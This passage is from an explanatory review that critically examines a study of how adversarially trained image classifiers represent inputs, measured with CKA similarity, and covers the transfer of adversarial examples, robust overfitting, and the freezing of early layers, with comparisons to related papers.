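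If that were the whole explanation, both networks should also resemble a standard network, but they do not in the last layer before the classifier. There, CKA with the standard network was 0.07 for Gabor and 0.02 for Snow, lower than for the $\ell_\infty$ network. The Gabor score is odd, though, because the Gabor and standard networks classified 93.1% and 94.9% of clean test images correctly, so they must have given the same correct answer on at least 88% of them. Since both layers separate the classes so well, a CKA near zero suggests that something other than class, such as a few dominant images, is controlling the score. Comparing the Gabor and Snow networks with a standard one at every layer, without the dominant images, would help to settle the question.

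The Snow network was the only robust network whose clean and adversarial representations were not similar, yet it classified 67% of its adversarial test images correctly, compared with 46% for the $\ell_\infty$ network. The attacks differ in strength, so the two percentages are not directly comparable, but the Snow result shows that a network can resist an attack fairly well without representing clean and adversarial images similarly.

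Similarity also depends on budget. For $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$, networks trained at neighbouring budgets had final-layer CKA scores between 0.75 and 0.92. For JPEG, the score between budgets of 25 and 37.5 was only 0.22. The pattern of similarity between $\ell_\infty$ and JPEG networks changed little as long as the researchers raised both budgets together. Similarity between $\ell_\infty$ and Gabor networks depended much more on the $\ell_\infty$ budget than on the Gabor one, as one would expect if the Gabor attack had little effect at any strength they tried.

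Cianfarani and colleagues propose using such comparisons to choose which threat models to train against together, but they did not train a network this way. Their accuracy table covers only the attack each network was trained on, so it doesn't show whether the Gabor network resists snow better than, say, the JPEG network does. That comparison would be an easy first test of whether similar representations predict shared robustness.

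Some of the same researchers later worked on robustness to several attacks more directly. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) is a benchmark that scores defences against many types and strengths of attack. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) deals with attacks that appear one after another. Its method fine-tunes a network on each new attack and adds a penalty during training to help preserve resistance to earlier ones.

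### Transfer of adversarial examples

An adversarial example made against one network often fools another, so an attacker may be able to fool a network they can't access. Cianfarani and colleagues measured this transfer among six networks, one standard and one robust at each of widths 1, 5 and 10. They conclude that examples transfer worst from robust networks to standard ones, and attribute this to the difference in how the two kinds of network represent inputs.

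Their own figures do not support the first part of that conclusion. The figures are each target network's accuracy on the transferred examples, but the targets start from different clean accuracies, so the fall from clean accuracy measures the damage better. The table below gives that fall for every pairing of two different networks, using the clean accuracies in the preprint and leaving out one doubtful entry.

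| Examples made against | Network attacked | Fall in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Another standard | 76 to 93 |
| Robust | Standard | 16 to 32 |
| Robust | Another robust | 16 to 23 |
| Standard | Robust | 0 to 2 |

Adversarial examples transfer worst from standard networks to robust ones. Examples made against the standard WRN-28-10 have almost no effect on the accuracy of the robust WRN-28-10. Examples made against the robust network lower the standard network's accuracy by about 16 points for WRN-28-10 and 32 points for WRN-28-1. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that robust networks are highly resistant to examples made against standard ones, which makes their conclusion even more puzzling.

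The preprint lists the robust WRN-28-10's accuracy on adversarial examples made against the standard WRN-28-1 as 97%, which is probably a misprint for 87%. The robust network gets only about 88% of clean test images right, and an attack should not raise its accuracy by nine points. Its accuracy on examples made against each of the other two standard networks is 88%.

The similarity measurements also give only weak support to the study's explanation for why adversarial examples transfer poorly between standard and robust networks. The researchers made adversarial examples against a WRN-28-10, ran them through both that network and a target, and measured the similarity (CKA) between corresponding layers. When both networks were standard or both were robust, similarity was high in the early layers and fell towards the end. When the WRN-28-10 was robust and the target was standard, similarity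 dropped immediately after the first layer. The researchers infer that the examples disturb the standard network differently and so fail to fool it. But examples from the robust WRN-28-10 lowered accuracy by 16 to 18 points in standard networks and by 18 to 23 points in other robust networks, a small difference given how sharply early-layer similarity differed. The researchers did not run the same comparison for transfer from standard to robust networks, where the attacks do fail.

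A simpler explanation for that failure is that a robust network has trained on changes designed to fool it, and changes designed to fool a standard network usually affect it much less. Attacks work better in the other direction, and the asymmetric overlap that Jones et al. found may help to explain why. If standard networks rely partly on the features that robust networks use and partly on more fragile ones, then an attack on the shared features will damage both networks, while an attack on the fragile features will damage only the standard network.

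## How layers change during training, and what the authors recommend

Besides comparing trained networks, Cianfarani and colleagues followed networks during training to see when each layer settles and how steadily.

### When each layer settles

The researchers trained the networks for 100 epochs, or full passes through the training images. After every epoch, they ran clean images through the network and computed the CKA between a layer's representation and the same layer's representation at epoch 100. A layer that has stopped changing scores close to 1. They tracked the output of each of the network's three main groups of layers and of the pooling layer after them, which averages each channel over the whole image and feeds the classifier. They did this for standard training, adversarial training with PGD, and TRADES, and averaged the scores over three runs with different starting weights.

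Under all three training methods, the first two groups closely resembled their final state after about ten epochs. The pattern largely held at other widths and smaller budgets, but at 16/255 the second group took longer to approach its final state. Early layers tend to have high CKA with one another even in networks trained on different tasks, so these curves alone are weak evidence that the early layers have finished learning.

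The later layers were less steady. In standard training they changed gradually, and each epoch's representation most resembled those of nearby epochs. In wide networks trained adversarially at 8/255, loss on unseen adversarial examples began to rise after about epoch 30, while loss on the training ones kept falling. The later layers then moved sharply away from both their epoch-30 state and their final state, sometimes with large jumps between consecutive epochs, and approached the final state again only later in training. The effect was stronger in representations of adversarial images than of clean ones.

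The narrowest network, WRN-28-1, trained steadily at every perturbation budget, while wider ones did not. At a budget of 16/255, the instability in wider networks started much sooner and reached earlier layers.

### Whether the late layers overfit

Cianfarani and colleagues conclude that the late layers overfit during adversarial training and the early ones do not. Robust overfitting was already well known. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. Its robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, and then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. They saw the same decline on three other datasets, including ImageNet, and under both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks.

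The decline occurred at every network width that Rice and colleagues tried, and smoother learning-rate schedules did not prevent it. Penalties on large weights and several kinds of data augmentation worked no better on their own than stopping training early. For a ResNet-18, holding back 1,000 training images to decide when to stop gave a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best copy of the network saved during training.

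In the layer-by-layer measurements at 8/255, the late layers start to change at about the same time as the loss on unseen adversarial examples starts to rise, while the early layers remain stable. The overfitting may therefore be located in the late layers, but there are several reasons to doubt that the change in those layers is the overfitting itself.

The late layers' similarity to their final state drops after epoch 30 and recovers later, so their representation at epoch 30 was closer to the final one than those in between were. If distance from the epoch-30 state measured overfitting, the network should have overfitted most in the middle of training and then partly recovered. But in the experiments by Rice and colleagues, robust accuracy was still poor at the end. The timing also fits overfitting less well at 16/255, where large changes begin very early in training.

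Movement in a late layer may not reach the classifier. When the researchers trained against the JPEG attack, the output of the third group moved more than it did in $\ell_\infty$ training, but the pooling layer after it, which supplies the classifier's only input, converged more smoothly. The JPEG-trained network still had a gap of about 46 percentage points between its robust accuracy on training and test images.

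CKA is another reason for doubt. Its score could drop sharply just because a few images started or stopped dominating a layer, even if the other images are still arranged much as before.

TRADES is the clearest counterexample. Cianfarani and colleagues report, in the appendix to their preprint and again in the published version, that the unstable pattern disappeared when they trained with TRADES. They treat this as a sign that CKA can detect meaningful differences in how networks train. But TRADES does not prevent robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues found that a TRADES network's robust test error rose from 44.1% at its best to 50.6% at the end of training. *The Effectiveness of Random Forgetting for Robust Generalization* (Ramkumar, Zonooz and Arani, 2024) reports that a WRN-34-10 lost 9.2 points of robust accuracy between its best and last epochs with TRADES, and 8.3 with ordinary adversarial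 training.

These were different training runs from those in the 2022 study, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a network can overfit badly without sharp changes in its late layers. TRADES and PGD training also produced very similar final representations in a WRN-28-5, so any differences in how the late layers change during PGD training seem to have little effect on the final result.

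Controlling which layers can learn is a better test than observing how they change. Gowda, Zonooz and Arani (2024), in *Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training*, did this with a ResNet-18, which has four main blocks of layers. They first trained the network on clean CIFAR-10 images. Then they reset some of the blocks to random weights, froze the rest, and trained only the reset blocks adversarially. Training the last two blocks led to more overfitting than training the first two or the middle two. Training only early blocks gave low accuracy. Training the middle two gave fairly stable robust accuracy, and higher clean and robust accuracy than training the whole network adversarially.

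This supports the idea that robust overfitting happens in the late layers. However, the last two blocks of a ResNet-18 contain about 94% of its weights, so they may overfit because of their size rather than their position. The frozen blocks had also learned only from clean images, unlike the early layers in ordinary adversarial training. Gowda and colleagues do not cite the 2022 study and seem to have reached the idea independently.

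### What the last layer loses

To explain why networks overfit, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) propose in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* that the networks stop using features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks.

Write $g_j(x)$ for the activation of neuron $j$ in the layer that feeds the classifier, and $W_{ij}$ for the weight connecting that neuron to class $i$. The network's score for class $i$ is the sum of the products $g_j(x)W_{ij}$, so each product is one neuron's contribution. Wei and colleagues list these contributions for adversarial test images of class $i$ and average the lists to get a vector $A_i$. They then compare each pair of classes:

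$$C_{ij} = \frac{A_i \cdot A_j}{\|A_i\|\,\|A_j\|}$$

A high value means the network relies on many of the same neurons to recognise both classes. Adding up the positive values for all pairs of different classes gives an overall measure of sharing.

Cianfarani and colleagues trained a variant of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. The network's use of features shared between classes increased until robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 108, but this sharing had dropped considerably by the end of training. Their explanation is that wheels in a picture of a car also raise the score for "truck", which is penalized as entirely wrong under the training label. While the loss is high, learning about wheels still reduces it, because wheels help to rule out birds, frogs and the other classes. Once the loss is low, the easiest way to reduce it further is to rely less on wheels and more on features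 that only cars have. Robust accuracy on new images then falls.

Softer labels, which give some credit to similar classes, should therefore reduce the problem. Wei and colleagues tested this by training a network partly on the outputs of another network and found little difference in sharing between its best and last saved copies. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) had also attributed the problem to networks excessively memorising labels that give all the credit to one class.

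If the labels are the cause, the effect may just be easiest to see in the late layers. The sharing measure covers only the final layer, so it can't show whether earlier layers also lose shared features. Wei and colleagues study which features each class relies on rather than comparing layers over time, but their finding is compatible with overfitting in late layers.

### Freezing early layers

Cianfarani and colleagues make three recommendations:

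- Freeze early layers in stages once they have settled, to make training cheaper.
- Add penalties during training that make layers differ more from one another, which might improve clean accuracy.
- Use similarity between networks to choose which attacks to train against together.

They tested only freezing. They trained WRN-28-5 networks adversarially for 100 epochs, froze the first group of layers at various points in the first 40 epochs, and recorded each network's highest robust accuracy on held-out images. Freezing after two epochs gave about 43%. Freezing later gave higher accuracy up to about epoch 20, after which the gains levelled off at 46% to 47%. The CKA curves for most layers in the first group flattened at around the same time.

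This experiment is useful evidence because it does not depend on CKA. It confirms that the first group can stop learning early without much loss, although waiting until epoch 20 is safer than stopping after the ten epochs that the main CKA result suggests. The experiment did not cover the second group.

Freezing layers would save little computation, however. PGD has to trace the loss back to the pixels, so every attack step still runs forwards and backwards through the frozen layers. Suppose a forward pass, a backward pass to the pixels and the calculation of the weight changes each take one unit of computation. Ten attack steps then take 20 units, and the training update takes 3. Only the update needs less computation, because its backward pass can stop at the frozen layers and their weight changes don't have to be calculated. The first group does about a third of the network's computation,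 so freezing it saves about two-thirds of a unit out of 23, or 3%. In standard training, which has no attack steps, it would save two-thirds of a unit out of 3, or 22%.

The same experiment also gives some reason to doubt that there was much overfitting to explain. The networks frozen at epoch 40 trained normally until then, well past the point where overfitting began, and their best robust accuracy was no more than about 47%. A WRN-28-5 in the preprint's tables has a robust accuracy of 45.4% on test images and 93.4% on training images, which suggests it was saved late in training. If the runs are comparable, overfitting lowered this network's robust accuracy by only a couple of points, compared with eight in the main example from Rice and colleagues. The rise in loss may mostly reflect growing confidence in wrong answers.

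### Making layers differ

*Layer-wise Regularized Adversarial Training using Layers Sustainability Analysis (LSA) framework*, which appeared in February 2022, had already proposed analysing a network to choose critical layers for special treatment during adversarial training. Cianfarani and colleagues add the specific aim of restoring the differences between layers that adversarial training removes.

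The evidence that this would help is mixed. Gowda and colleagues developed a training method, CURE, that raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 82.8% to 86.8% and its robust accuracy against PGD from 51.3% to 54.9%. In the CURE-trained network's CKA heatmap, the similarity between layers fell between those of standard and adversarially trained networks. This is consistent with greater differences between layers improving clean accuracy, but CURE changes several parts of training at once and does not aim to make layers differ. But in the contrastive-learning experiments by Ghofrani and colleagues, clean accuracy rose as distant layers became more alike.

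### Shrinking or restricting late layers

The preprint by Cianfarani and colleagues also proposed reducing the capacity of deep layers, but the published version dropped this and added the freezing proposal. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2021), which the 2022 study cites, had already provided good evidence for smaller late layers.

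Huang and colleagues started from a WRN-34-10, whose three groups each contain five residual blocks. They trained all 125 combinations of one, three, five, seven or nine blocks per group. The five most robust networks all had one or three blocks in the last group. The best network had nine, seven and one blocks in its three groups, and about half as many weights as the original, which ranked 45th. Narrowing the last group from a width factor of 10 to 4 also improved robustness, but removing the group made the network about two points less robust than the original.

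Narrowing either of the first two groups to a width factor of 4 reduced robustness. This is evidence against Cianfarani and colleagues' suggestion that extra width may be of little use in a robust network's early layers. It seems that early layers with similar representations can still differ in ways that affect robustness.

Huang and colleagues attribute their result to how sharply a network's output can change when its input changes slightly. Extra width and depth help a network fit adversarial examples, but they also allow small changes to grow as they pass through it. Near the output, the harm from this growth seems to outweigh the benefit of a better fit.

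If excess capacity in late layers caused robust overfitting, shrinking those layers should also reduce the fall from best to final robust accuracy. Huang and colleagues give both figures for CIFAR-10, and the falls work out as follows:

| Network and training method | Fall with original design, points | Fall with smaller share of capacity in late layers, points |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, adversarial training | 2.8 | 2.0 |
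| DenseNet-121, adversarial training | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| DARTS (design found by automated search), adversarial training | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| Wide ResNet, adversarial training | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Wide ResNet, TRADES | 3.0 | 2.5 |

The fall shrinks in four of the five cases but doesn't disappear in any of them. It grows in the fifth, the Wide ResNet with ordinary adversarial training, which is the closest match to the 2022 study. The redesigned Wide ResNet also had wider early groups to keep its total size about the same, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the late layers. Still, the capacity of the late layers seems to be at most part of the cause.

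Later methods restrict what late layers can memorise without making them smaller. Ramkumar and colleagues periodically reset randomly chosen weights in the later layers and then retrain the network. They chose these layers because earlier research had linked them to memorisation. On a ResNet-18 variant, this reduced the fall from 7.9 points to 0.2. But their method also keeps a running average of the network's weights. Another method in their comparison achieved the same 0.2 by combining weight averaging with softer labels, without targeting specific layers.

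CURE selects individual weights rather than whole layers, updating only those that more strongly affect the loss on clean and adversarial images. A slowly changing copy of the network also guides training. With CURE, a ResNet-18 variant ended training at its best robust accuracy, 50.2% against AutoAttack, while with ordinary adversarial training robust accuracy fell from 48.2% to 42.5%. When Gowda and colleagues tested the components separately on a ResNet-18, selective updating alone raised robust accuracy only from 48.4% to 49.1% and lowered clean accuracy from 82.4% to 81.3%. Adding the slowly changing copy raised robust accuracy to 49.7% and clean accuracy to 86.8%, so selective updating does not explain most of the improvement in clean accuracy.
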